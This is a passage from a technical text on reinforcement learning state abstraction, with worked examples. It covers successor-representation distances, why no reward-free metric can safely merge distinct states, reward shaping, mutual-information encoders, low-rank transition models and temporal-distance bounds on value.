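where the sum runs over all goals g. As written, this cannot hold for negative rewards. If the reward is −1 in one state and 0 elsewhere, the right-hand side is negative whenever the distance for that goal is positive, but the left-hand side never is. The proof assumes "without loss of generality" that no weight is negative. For a fixed policy, we can arrange this by adding a constant to the reward, but the bound must then use the new weights. The simpler correction is to replace each α_g with its absolute value.

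A second problem is that the policy in these distances depends on the goal, but the proof adds up the values of pursuing each goal as if one policy earned them all. In the corridor with a reward of 1 at each end, an agent in state 3 can earn 8.1 by going to either state 1 or state 5, but it cannot do both and earn the sum of 16.2. Using the same policy for every goal makes the bound sound, but it is then weaker than the row-difference identity. For the swapping states A and B, each of the two goals gives a distance of 10, so the corrected bound for rewards of 1 and −1 is 20, although the true maximum is 1.053.

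Proposition 6.3 also states that if every state can be a goal, the learned encoding is sufficient for learning the optimal values of any state reward. The proof relies on the claim that an optimal policy for any reward is a series of policies for reaching states, which can be false when actions have random outcomes. Suppose one action leads to X with probability 0.6 and otherwise to a dead end, another does the same for Y, and a third leads to X or Y with equal probability. If X and Y are equally good, the third action is best, but an agent seeking only X would choose the first and an agent seeking only Y would choose the second. Blier and colleagues likewise caution that values for single goals don't contain the information needed to optimise a mixture of goals. The encoding might still be sufficient, but this proof doesn't show that it is.

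Hansen-Estruch and colleagues tested the encoding on a simulated robot arm that had to open or close a drawer or press a button, using 50,000 stored steps from a noisy expert as training data. With their method, the arm reached the goal in 53% of drawer trials, compared with 48% for the next best method, a policy trained directly on pixels. With irrelevant video playing in the background, the rates were 45% for their method and 28% for the best alternative. In the environment with both a button and a drawer, an encoder trained to reconstruct images did better than theirs, at 52% against 44%. When the agent saw the goal only as an example from a different scene, their method succeeded in 40% of trials and the next best in 28%. Every task involved reaching a single goal, so these results do not test the bound for arbitrary rewards.

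## Why no reward-free metric works for every reward

The successor distance bounds differences in value for all rewards of limited size, but it never puts two distinct states at distance zero. Any other metric that works for every reward has the same limitation, because whatever values we assign to the states, some reward makes those values optimal.

### Every value function belongs to some reward

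The proof rests on two premises. The first is that reward can be any function of the state. The second is that the optimal value function is the only bounded solution of the Bellman optimality equation,

V(s) = r(s) + γ max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

The second premise follows from the same shrinking argument that gave the bisimulation metric exactly one solution.

Now choose any bounded function v on the states and define the reward

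r(s) = v(s) − γ max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Moving the last term to the other side gives the Bellman optimality equation for r, with v in place of V. Since v solves the equation, it is the optimal value function for r. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses the same step to work out which rewards share the same optimal policies.

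For example, suppose we want the corridor's five states to have the values 3, 1, 4, 1 and 5, with γ = 0.9. From state 2, the agent can step to state 1 (worth 3) or state 3 (worth 4), so the reward in state 2 has to be 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.6. The other rewards follow in the same way.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen value | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Best value one step away | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
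| Reward that produces it | 0.3 | −2.6 | 3.1 | −3.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a metric puts two distinct states s and t at distance zero. Let v be 1 in s and 0 everywhere else. The construction gives a reward whose optimal value function is v, so the optimal values of s and t differ by 1. The metric fails for this reward because no constant multiple of a zero distance can bound that difference. The same argument works for a fixed policy if we replace the maximum over actions with the policy's average over them.

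Requiring only continuous values does not help much. Continuity at s means that for any tolerance, all states within some radius of s have values within that tolerance of the value of s. With the same v and a tolerance of one half, that radius can contain no state except s. A metric under which every value function is continuous must therefore isolate every state, leaving some empty space around it. In a finite environment, any metric with no zero distances between different states does this. If the state is a position on a continuous line, however, ordinary distance does not, because every position has others arbitrarily close to it.

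The identity metric puts any two distinct states at distance 1. Le Lan and colleagues prove that every function is continuous under this metric and that every bounded function is Lipschitz. They do not expect the metric to generalise well, since an agent in a new state cannot use what it learned in others. At the opposite extreme, if all distances are zero, only constant functions are continuous.

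### The smallest possible distance

The argument so far rules out zero but not very small distances. To get a number, consider rewards between −1 and 1. Let v be c in s, −c in t and 0 in every other state. The expected value of the next state is always between −c and c, so the reward that produces v is never larger in size than c + γc. If we set c = 1/(1 + γ), the reward stays within its limits, and the values of s and t differ by

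2c = 2/(1 + γ),

which is about 1.053 at γ = 0.9. Any metric that bounds differences in optimal value for all these rewards must put every two distinct states at least this far apart. If an agent merges s and t and gives them a single value, that value is wrong by at least 0.526 for one of them under this reward.

For states 1 and 2 of the corridor, the construction gives a reward of about 0.053 in state 1, −1 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere. The agent can stay in state 1 forever, for a value of 0.526. From state 2 it receives −1 and then moves to state 1, for a value of −1 + 0.9 × 0.526 = −0.526.

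The same limit holds for the successor representation M of any policy. Let u be the row of M for s minus the row for t, and let D be the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is the successor distance. Since M(I − γP) = I, we have

u − γuP = e,

where e is 1 in the column for s, −1 in the column for t and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying u by P spreads each entry over the columns without changing its total, and entries of opposite sign may cancel, so the absolute values in uP add up to at most D. Those in e add up to 2. Hence 2 ≤ D + γD, and D is at least 2/(1 + γ).

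States A and B from the previous section are exactly this far apart. They swap at each step, so uP = −u and the inequality becomes an equality. That environment allows only one policy, so the optimal values reach the same limit. Therefore, no larger minimum can hold in every environment for either kind of value.

If rewards can be of any size, there is no finite bound, since for any two distinct states we can scale up a reward that separates them. A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an agent's behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that a policy's worst loss over all rewards that fit the behaviour can grow without limit unless we restrict the size of the rewards.

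### What the theorem forbids

The theorem means that no agent can merge two distinct states and be certain that their values agree for every reward. It holds whatever the transitions are, so a more accurate model of the dynamics does not help. It also covers rewards that depend on actions, because these include rewards that depend only on the state.

However, this result applies only to a metric that we fix before we know the reward. The bisimulation metric can put two states at distance zero and still bound the difference between their values, because we compute the metric from the reward in question.

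The theorem also depends on rewards being free to differ between the two states. For example, the agent can never leave either of the identical empty rooms E and F. If reward can be any function of the state, the rooms can have very different values. If we allow only rewards that are equal in both rooms, their values are always equal and merging them is safe. But we have to assume this restriction, because the transitions alone don't determine whether the rewards are equal.

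### Are the rewards realistic?

The rewards in the proof, such as −2.6 and 3.1 in adjacent cells of a corridor, look arbitrary, and perhaps nobody would ask an agent to optimise them. A guarantee that fails only for such rewards might be good enough.

Ordinary goals are enough to rule out merging any two states. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 in a goal state g and 0 elsewhere. Every other state gives no immediate reward, so its value is at most γ times the highest value of any state. The highest value must therefore belong to g, and it is at least 1 because the agent collects the reward there immediately. Every other state is then worth at least 1 − γ less than g, which is 0.1 at γ = 0.9. Merging two distinct states therefore gives the wrong values for the task of reaching either one.

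The objection is more convincing when states are very detailed. Two camera images that differ in one pixel are different states, but hardly anyone would want the agent to reach one and not the other, so a designer might reasonably exclude rewards that distinguish them.

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, treats this kind of exclusion as a matter of degree. He studies methods such as forward-backward representations, which reduce each reward to a short list of numbers and so treat some different rewards as the same. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* likewise describes representing every reward exactly as intractable in large environments. Ollivier chooses a prior, a probability distribution over rewards, and aims for good average performance under it.

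The prior determines how much the proof's rewards matter. Under Ollivier's white noise prior, rewards in different states are independent, while under his Dirichlet prior, rewards that change sharply from one step to the next are less likely. In the environment with swapping states, a reward of 1 in A and −1 in B is exactly as likely under white noise as a reward of 1 in both. Under the Dirichlet prior, the first reward is about seven times less likely than the second, because it changes by 2 at every step. Neither prior rules out the first reward, so neither gives a guarantee for every reward, but a designer who accepts the Dirichlet prior has less reason to worry about it.

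### Can a bound be useful if it never reaches zero?

A bound of 1.053 may be small compared with the values themselves. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, values range from −10 to 10, so the minimum distance is about 5% of the range. In general this fraction is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), so it shrinks as the agent looks further ahead, to about 0.5% at γ = 0.99 and 0.05% at γ = 0.999.

Such a bound can help an agent to estimate values. Since the optimal values of neighbouring states in the corridor differ by at most 2, an agent that knows state 5 is worth 10 can infer that state 4 is worth at least 8. (The section on temporal distance develops bounds of this kind.)

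Choosing actions is more demanding. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, as in the original corridor. For any two neighbouring states, some such reward makes their optimal values differ by exactly 1. For example, a reward of 1 in states 1 to 3 and 0 in the other two gives states 3 and 4 values of 10 and 9. States further apart can differ by at least as much. A metric for all these rewards must therefore put every two states at distance 1 or more. By the rule from the first section, the best action in one state is then certain to be best in another only if its margin over the next-best action exceeds 2. The largest margin in the original corridor is 1.71, so although right is the best action in all five states, we can't use this metric to infer that for one state from the Q-values of another.

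### Does value preservation ask too much?

Differences in value sometimes don't affect what an agent should do. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide an agent while it learns. Badly chosen extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. In slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes an experiment in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

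Ng and colleagues avoid this by choosing any function Φ on the states, called a potential, and adding

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over a whole path, the added rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀),

because every later term cancels. The value of starting in s₀ therefore falls by Φ(s₀) under every policy, and the ranking of policies from that state stays the same. They also prove that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, any other change to the reward can make the agent's learned policy suboptimal in some environment.

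Since Φ is arbitrary, shaping can give the states any values we like. Klassen points out that choosing Φ = V* makes every optimal value zero. In the corridor, all five states then have the same value, but right is still better than left by 0.656 in state 1. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that starts learning with the potential added to its initial Q-values. In this sense the potential acts like an initial guess, so it seems unreasonable to require a metric to account for it.

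Skalse and colleagues show that changing the reward can make any function the optimal value function without changing the best actions in any state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a related theorem for agents that receive a bonus for randomising their actions. For any values and any policy that gives every action a positive probability, exactly one reward makes both optimal. With five states and two actions, for example, a reward consists of ten numbers. The policy accounts for five of them, and the other five are enough to give each of the five states any value.

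These results show that an agent can choose well in a fixed environment without correct values, but they don't show that merging states is safe. Shaping generally needs rewards that depend on the action or the next state. If reward may depend only on the current state, the added term must have the same expected value for every action. In the corridor, Φ must then be equal in all five states, so shaping cannot change any difference in value. Even then, an agent can still choose well without correct values. As long as values increase from state 1 to state 5, right is the best action everywhere, whether state 5 is worth 1 more than state 4 or 1,000 more.

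An agent may still need the values that its current choices do not reveal. In the earlier example of a rich and a poor state with the same best action, an agent that merged them chose badly one step before reaching them. An agent may also need these values if the environment changes. Cao and colleagues show that if we know an agent's policies in two sufficiently different environments, only one reward fits both, up to an added constant. Two rewards that lead to the same policy in one environment but differ by more than a constant must therefore lead to different policies in the other. An agent that discarded the difference between these rewards because it did not affect its choices in the first environment could not recover it.

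If rewards can depend on actions, the theorem's conclusion still holds for a metric that only has to preserve choices. Whatever the transitions are, a reward could make left best in one state and right best in another, so merging the two states would still be unsafe. When reward depends only on the state, the transitions determine some choices before the reward is known.

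## What transitions settle whatever the reward

If reward depends only on the state, the Bellman equation splits every Q-value into two parts:

Q*(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σ P(x | s, a) V*(x),

where the sum runs over all next states x. The first part is the same for every action. The second part, the future part, depends on s only through the next-state distribution. If two states s and s′ have the same next-state distribution for every action, their future parts are equal, so

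Q*(s, a) − Q*(s′, a) = r(s) − r(s′) for every action a.

The two states therefore have the same ranking of actions, the same margins between actions and the same best action, whatever the reward.

Suppose the corridor has an alcove where left leads to state 2 and right leads to state 4, as in state 3. The agent may start in the alcove, but no other state leads there. With the usual reward in state 5, right is worth 8.1 in state 3 and left 6.561. If the alcove has a reward of −2, the same actions are worth 6.1 and 4.561 there, so right is better by 1.539 in both states. If we move the reward from state 5 to state 1, left becomes the better action in both, again by equal margins.

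This is consistent with the theorem of the previous section. The values of state 3 and the alcove differ by 2, so an agent can't use a single value for both. But it can store one policy and one set of future values for both, and add each state's own reward when it needs the full value.

The result also covers rewards that include a fixed penalty for each action or a bonus for reaching a particular state, as long as neither depends on the state the agent is leaving. If going left were penalized in the alcove but not in state 3, the best actions in those two states could differ.

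Two states can rank their actions the same way for every reward without having identical next-state distributions. Suppose the alcove is slippery, so that either action fails half the time and leaves the agent where it is. Its next-state distributions no longer match those of state 3, but the choice between left and right still depends only on the values of states 2 and 4. The ranking is therefore the same as in state 3 for every reward, although the margin is half as large. In general, two actions a and b rank the same way in s and s′ for every reward exactly when P(· | s′, a) − P(· | s′, b) is a positive multiple of P(· | s, a) − P(· | s, b), or when both differences are zero. Otherwise, the actions would rank differently in s and s′ under some assignment of values to the next states, and the previous section showed that every assignment is optimal for some reward.

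### Approximate matches

When the next-state distributions are similar but not identical, the future parts of the two Q-values differ by at most

γ × ½ Σ |P(x | s, a) − P(x | s′, a)| × (highest V* − lowest V*).

The middle factor is the total variation between the two distributions. The proof is the same as for the successor distance, with next-state probabilities in place of visits and values in place of rewards. Again, the bound depends only on the gap between the highest and lowest values, which gives the factor of ½. *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) uses the same inequality for functions in general.

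The range of optimal values is at most the range of rewards divided by 1 − γ, a bound that *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) also uses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, values span at most 10. If an action leads to a prize with probability 0.50 from one state and 0.51 from another, and otherwise to the same dead end, the total variation is 0.01 and the future parts differ by at most 0.09. If this holds for every action, the best action in one state is also best in the other when its margin over the alternatives exceeds 0.18. A metric that had to bound whole values for all these rewards could not guarantee this for margins below 2, because it would have to include the current reward, which can't affect the choice.

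We can't tighten the bound without further assumptions about reward, because some reward function gives the highest value to every state that is more likely under one distribution than under the other, and the lowest value to the rest.

### Deterministic environments

In a deterministic environment, taking the same action in two states leads either to the same next state or to different ones. The total variation is 0 in the first case and 1, its maximum, in the second. When it is 1, the bound is γ times the range of values, a bound that holds for any two states.

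In the corridor, going right from states 3 and 4 leads to states 4 and 5. The future parts are 8.1 and 9, a difference of 0.9, but the bound for rewards between 0 and 1 is 9. The bound is also 9 for states 1 and 4, which are further apart. Exact matches occur only at the walls, where left takes the agent from states 1 and 2 to state 1, and right takes it from states 4 and 5 to state 5. No two of the five original states match for both actions.

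Continuous environments have the same problem. *Sample Complexity of Neural Policy Mirror Descent for Policy Optimization* (2023) adds the difference in immediate cost to the future-value bound and concludes that nearby states have similar Q-values. The result requires the total variation between next-state distributions to shrink smoothly as states get closer. A robot arm that moves deterministically violates this condition, because if two starting positions a millimetre apart lead to end positions a millimetre apart, the total variation is still 1.

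The bound is more informative when outcomes are very random. *Spectral State Compression of Markov Processes* (Zhang and Wang, 2018) treats New York taxi trips as steps of a random walk around the city and groups locations by where trips from them go. Passengers from two neighbouring blocks may travel to each destination in similar proportions, so the total variation distance between the blocks can be small.

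### Matching states or matching groups

The results so far compare next states one by one. If we relax this and require only that actions lead to the same groups of similar states, the guarantee depends on reward again.

The identical empty rooms E and F, which the agent never leaves, can be put in one group. Left leads to E from state J and to F from state K, while right leads from both states to a third room that the agent also never leaves. Each action therefore leads to the same group from J as from K. If the reward is 1 in E, −1 in F and 0 elsewhere, left is worth 9 in J and −9 in K, while right is worth 0 in both. The best action is then left in J and right in K, so an agent that always takes the same action in both states gets 9 less than the best action would give in one of them. Equal rewards in E and F would rule this out, but as before, we would have to assume them.

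Zhang and Wang name the two conditions separately for Markov chains without actions. A chain is aggregatable if all states in a group have the same next-state distribution, and lumpable if they have the same probability of moving to each group. Every aggregatable chain is lumpable, but some lumpable chains are not aggregatable. Congeduti and Oliehoek (2022), in *A Cross-Field Review of State Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, explain that if the weaker condition holds for each action, the groups behave like the states of a Markov process, so the agent can predict the next group from the current one. To ensure that the best policy over groups is also best in the original MDP, they also require equal rewards within each group, as bisimilarity does.

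The approximate version makes the role of reward explicit. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider rewards between 0 and R_max and show that merging states introduces an error into each update of the Q-values of at most

ε_R + γ R_max ε_T / (2(1 − γ)).

Here ε_T is the largest sum of absolute differences between a state's probabilities of reaching each group and its own group's average probabilities. ε_R is the largest difference between a state's reward and its group's average reward. The second term is the future-value bound applied to groups. The first term now matters for choices, because the agent's actions may lead to states whose rewards it has averaged. Jiang and colleagues accept such errors because data are limited, and larger groups give the agent more samples per group.

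Learned representations often match states only by group. A self-predictive encoder learns to predict the next state's code from the current code and action. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) points out that the encoder produces both the input and the target of this prediction. If it gives E and F the same code, it can also give J and K the same code and still predict perfectly.

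### Forward and state-only information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) study several objectives based on it. One is forward information, the mutual information between the next state's code and the current state's code together with the action. They prove that an encoder maximising forward information is sufficient for every reward that depends only on the state, meaning that two states with the same code have the same optimal Q-values. The proof assumes the data include every state and action.

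This objective also compares next states by their codes, but it avoids the problem with groups. A single code for all states would make prediction perfect, but the forward information would be zero because there would be nothing to predict. At the maximum, the codes contain as much information about transitions as the states themselves. The encoder can then merge two states only if they have the same distribution over individual next states for every action. The agent must also arrive in the two states in a fixed ratio, so that neither the previous state nor the action helps to predict which of them comes next.

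For example, suppose a lamp in the corridor is on with probability one half at every step, independently of everything else. "State 3 with the lamp on" and "state 3 with the lamp off" meet both conditions, so the encoder may merge them. But if the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the lamp is on, their values differ by 1, which seems to contradict the sufficiency result.

Rakelly and colleagues' proof adds up rewards starting from the step after the current one, so the Q-values in their theorem are what we have called the future part. Elsewhere the paper gives a Bellman equation that includes the current reward, and under that definition the theorem would be false. In the theorem, "sufficient" means that the code is enough to choose the best action and to predict rewards from the next step on, but not necessarily to determine the full value of the current state.

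This omission is harmless for an agent that only has to act. No earlier action can make the lamp more likely to be on, so the agent can plan correctly with the average value of the two states. In the earlier example of a rich state and a poor state, the agent's actions determined which one it reached, so maximising forward information would have distinguished them.

Rewards that depend on actions are a more serious exception, as Rakelly and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the agent receives a reward for going left when the lamp is on and right when it is off. An agent that sees the lamp can collect the reward at every step, but one whose code omits the lamp can only guess.

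State-only information measures how well the current code predicts a later one, without using the action. Rakelly and colleagues show with a four-state example that this isn't sufficient. From s₀ and s₃ the agent can go to s₁ or s₂, but the action that leads to s₂ from s₀ leads to s₁ from s₃, and the other action does the reverse. From s₁ and s₂ the agent goes back to s₀ or s₃. If it acts at random, s₀ and s₃ have the same next-state distribution, so merging them leaves the state-only information at 1 bit, while the forward information falls from 2 bits to 1. Reward is available only in s₂, so the agent has to take different actions in s₀ and s₃. With the two merged, it achieves a return of 0.5 instead of the optimal 1.0.

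*A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general account of what the action adds. It studies self-predictive encoders that start from distinct features and learn in a way that prevents collapse. Under strong assumptions, including random actions and symmetric transitions, each action multiplies a feature's expected value by some factor λ per step. An encoder that ignores actions keeps the features with the largest value for the square of the average λ across actions. One that uses actions keeps those with the largest average λ², which equals the square of the average λ plus the variance of λ across actions.

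The four-state example fits these assumptions if taking the same action twice returns the agent to where it was. One of the features that distinguish s₀ from s₃ is 1 in s₀ and s₂ and −1 in s₁ and s₃. One action leaves this feature unchanged (λ = 1) and the other reverses its sign (λ = −1). The average of λ is 0, so keeping the feature does not help an encoder that ignores actions. The average of λ² is 1, the highest possible.

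Rakelly and colleagues also tested the objectives on a video game in which the agent catches falling fruit. In one version it has to hold a gripper open to make the catch. A single action determines whether the gripper is open, so its current position doesn't help to predict its next one. After training on 50,000 steps of random play, the state-only encoding revealed the gripper's position no better than chance, and the agent that used it performed poorly. The agent with forward information did well in both versions of the game. (A third objective, which predicts actions, failed when it omitted the fruit; the section on action-based invariance returns to this.)

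The disadvantage of forward information is that the encoder has to keep everything that is predictable, including moving backgrounds that no task involves. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no general representation with less information would suffice for every reward.

### Low-rank transition models

Even if no two states match exactly, the transitions can limit which aspects of reward matter. In a low-rank model, every transition probability is a sum of d products,

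P(x | s, a) = χ₁(s, a) μ₁(x) + … + χ_d(s, a) μ_d(x),

where d is much smaller than the number of states.

For example, suppose that every action in a five-state environment enters the agent in one of two lotteries. The first sends it to state 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the second to state 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability. The current state and action determine only the chance of entering each lottery. Here χ₁ and χ₂ are those chances, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the lotteries' outcome probabilities. The expected reward at the next step is

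χ₁(s, a) × (r(1) + r(2))/2 + χ₂(s, a) × (r(3) + r(4) + r(5))/3.

A reward function on this environment consists of five numbers, but only the two averages affect the agent's choices. Moving a reward of 1 from state 1 to state 2 changes neither average, so the same actions remain optimal in every state.

Touati and colleagues prove this for any low-rank model. The agent reaches every future state through a transition, and each transition turns the reward function into the same d averages, Σ μ_k(x) r(x). If two rewards agree on all d averages, every policy has the same Q-values under both, so the same policies are optimal. (As in Rakelly and colleagues' proof, these Q-values leave out the current state's reward.)

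The μ features determine which rewards are equivalent, and Touati and colleagues show that an agent that predicts the discounted future sums of these features can find an optimal policy for any reward. The χ features determine which states are equivalent. If two states have the same χ for every action, they have the same next-state distributions, and the exact result from the start of this section applies. Zhang and Wang write a state's value in a Markov chain as its own reward plus a weighted sum of such features. They also show that if exact matches sort the states into d groups, the rank is at most d. This limit does not follow if only the transition probabilities between groups match.

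Theorists often assume a low rank because it makes learning tractable in very large environments. The agent usually has to learn the features too, and *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) treats this as the standard setting. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the experience needed then grows only polynomially with the rank, the length of the task and the required accuracy.

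However, deterministic environments gain little, because the rank of their transition matrix equals the number of different states that actions can lead to, which in the corridor is all five. Touati and colleagues argue that low rank is also unrealistic whenever single actions have small effects. The next state is then close to the current one, so the transition matrix is close to the identity matrix, which has full rank. In a random walk around a ring of n states, for instance, the matrix has eigenvalues cos(2πk/n), and about half of them are at least 0.707 in size, so no small set of features dominates.

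The successor representation of the same walk is easier to approximate. It adds up many steps, which magnifies small differences between eigenvalues. When γ is close to 1, one eigenvalue is very large and the others shrink roughly in proportion to 1/k², so a few features capture most of the matrix, though never all of it, because it always has full rank. Touati and colleagues suggest that this ease of approximation may be why forward-backward representations, which approximate successor measures, worked better in their tests than features from a low-rank model of single steps.

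## Temporal distance: comparing states by the steps between them

Neighbouring states in the corridor have similar optimal values because the agent can step from one to the other. Temporal distance generalises this idea. It is the number of steps, or a discounted equivalent, that the best policy needs to get from one state to another. Measuring it requires no reward and, unlike the successor representation, no policy fixed in advance.

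### The reachability bound

Suppose that transitions are deterministic, every reward lies between 0 and R, and the agent can get from s to s′ in k steps. One option in s is to walk to s′ and act optimally from there. The rewards along the way are never negative, and everything after the walk counts for γᵏ as much as it would from s′ itself. Hence

V*(s) ≥ γᵏ V*(s′).

The value of s can therefore fall short of the value of s′ by at most (1 − γᵏ)V*(s′). Since no value exceeds R/(1 − γ), two states that can each reach the other within k steps satisfy

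|V*(s) − V*(s′)| ≤ R(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

The right-hand side equals R(1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹), which is the most reward an agent could collect in k steps. An agent that starts in the worse of the two states loses at most this much.

In the corridor, with R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1 for neighbouring states and 3.439 for the two ends. It is exact for states 4 and 5, whose values are 9 and 10, and for states 1 and 5, whose values are 6.561 and 10. The values of states 1 and 2 differ by only 0.729, but as we saw earlier, for any two neighbours some reward makes their values differ by exactly 1. Similar rewards (1 in one of the two states and everywhere beyond it, 0 elsewhere) make the bound exact for every other pair, so in the corridor it is the smallest metric that bounds value differences for all rewards between 0 and 1. By comparison, the recursion with the state-identity anchor put every pair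 at distance 10.

The bound is sometimes larger than necessary. If an agent alternates between states A and B at every step, the states are one step apart, so the bound on their difference in value is 1. But their values differ by at most 0.526, because the agent can't stay in the better state.

The argument doesn't require reward to depend only on the state, so the bound also holds when reward depends on the action. As before, only the range of rewards matters, so if rewards lie between b and c, we replace R with c − b.

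When rewards are rare, the first inequality is more informative than the second. Suppose the agent knows only that state 5 is worth 2. State 4 is then worth at least 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and at most 2/0.9 ≈ 2.22, since otherwise state 5 would have to be worth more than 2. The two values therefore differ by at most 0.22, while the second inequality allows a difference of up to 1.

This is consistent with the proof that no reward-free metric can merge distinct states. Distinct states are at least one step apart, so the bound for them is at least R. The bound also distinguishes near states from far ones, although the difference fades with distance. At γ = 0.9, the bound for states seven steps apart is already more than half of R/(1 − γ), the limit for any two states. At γ = 0.99, the states must be 69 steps apart before the bound exceeds half the limit.

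### Distances when outcomes are random

If an action can have several outcomes, the number of steps between two states varies from one attempt to the next. There are three common ways to summarize these step counts as a single number.

The minimum action distance is the fewest steps in which the agent has any chance of arriving. Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Minimum Action Distance*, treat it as the basic measure of an environment's structure. The expected hitting time is the average number of steps until the agent first arrives, under whichever policy makes this average lowest. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, propose a third measure, which uses the successor representation M:

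d(s, g) = min over π of log( M^π(g, g) / M^π(s, g) ).

They call it the successor distance. We already use that name for the distance between two rows of M, so we will call this one the discounted successor distance.

Let T be the number of steps until the agent first reaches g, with γᵀ counted as zero if it never does. The agent cannot visit g before step T, so M^π(s, g) = E[γᵀ] · M^π(g, g). The distance is therefore −log E[γᵀ] for the policy that maximizes E[γᵀ]. If the trip always takes k steps, the distance is k · log(1/γ), so dividing by log(1/γ) converts it into steps.

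Here are two trips at γ = 0.9, each of which needs one successful action:

| Trip | Minimum action distance | Expected hitting time | Discounted successor distance, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action fails half the time, and the agent can try again | 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| The action leads to a dead end one time in ten | 1 | infinite | 2 |

All three measures remain quasimetrics under random transitions if we allow infinite distances and use the best policy for each trip. An agent going from s to g can always go to some state w first, so the best trip is never worse than the best trip via w. For the discounted measure, the averages of γᵀ for the two legs multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves the deterministic case and adds that a symmetric distance can't represent trips that take longer in one direction than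 in the other.

The sources seem to disagree about hitting times. Myers and colleagues write that defining distance this way breaks down when transitions are random. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) states that the optimal cost of reaching a goal obeys the triangle inequality in every MDP. The argument above supports Wang and colleagues. However, the distance stops being useful when there is some chance of never reaching the goal, because it becomes infinite.

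The triangle inequality can also fail for an agent that pursues some goals badly. Suppose an agent in the corridor steps from 1 to 2 when its goal is 2, and from 2 to 3 when its goal is 3. But when it is in state 1 and its goal is 3, it walks into the wall forever. The distance from 1 to 3 is then infinite, even though the distances from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 are one step each.

The value guarantee carries over to random transitions with E[γᵀ] in place of γᵏ. In terms of the discounted successor distance, it reads

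V*(s) ≥ e^(−d(s, s′)) V*(s′).

By Jensen's inequality, E[γᵀ] is at least γ raised to the average of T, so the expected hitting time also gives a valid bound, but it can be much weaker. For the trip with a dead end, the expected hitting time is infinite and guarantees nothing, while the discounted distance guarantees that s is worth at least 81% as much as g.

The minimum action distance gives no valid bound on value. Suppose an action in state s leads to g with probability 0.01 and to a dead end otherwise. The distance from s to g is 1. If g is worth 10, there are no other rewards, and the discount factor is 0.9, then s is worth 0.09, not the 9 we would infer from the distance. Steccanella and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is only a lower limit on the number of steps. They see this as an advantage because the distance stays the same when the probabilities change, as long as the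 same transitions remain possible.

### Average reward

As γ approaches 1, the two-way bound approaches R · k, so it should have a version for agents that don't discount. Such an agent can maximise its average reward per step. The bias of a state is the total reward the agent gains or loses by starting there, compared with collecting the average at every step.

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) defines the diameter D of an MDP as the largest expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another, using the fastest policy for each pair. While the agent travels from s to s′, it collects at least 0 per step, and the average reward is at most R, so it falls behind the average by at most R per step. The biases of any two states therefore differ by at most R · D. In the corridor, D is 4, and an agent that starts in state 1 collects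 exactly four fewer rewards of 1 than one that starts in state 5.

Bartlett and Tewari prove a sharper result in *REGAL* (2012, first published in 2009). For rewards between 0 and 1, the largest difference in bias is at most the one-way diameter, which counts only trips towards the state with the highest bias. Those trips are enough because the agent never needs to travel from that state to one with lower bias.

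### A vase one step from being broken

Many changes are irreversible. Suppose an agent can break a vase in one step but can never restore it, and can otherwise leave things as they are indefinitely. The temporal distance from intact to broken is 1, and the distance from broken to intact is infinite.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the first distance guarantees that the intact state is worth at least 0.9 times as much as the broken one. Even if the agent's task were to break the vase, starting with it intact would delay the agent by only one step. The second distance guarantees only that the broken state is worth at least 0. If the reward is 1 while the vase is intact and 0 afterwards, the two values are 10 and 0, the largest possible difference. An agent that treated the two states as one step apart in both directions would expect their values to differ by at most 1.

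The average-reward bound fails here too. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) defines an MDP as communicating if its diameter is finite, and this MDP is not communicating. The best average reward is 1 from the intact state and 0 from the broken one, so the gap in total reward grows at every step.

A slow repair is hardly better than none if the agent discounts heavily. If restoring the vase took 50 steps, the bound would be 9.95 out of a possible 10 at γ = 0.9, and 39.5 out of a possible 100 at γ = 0.99.

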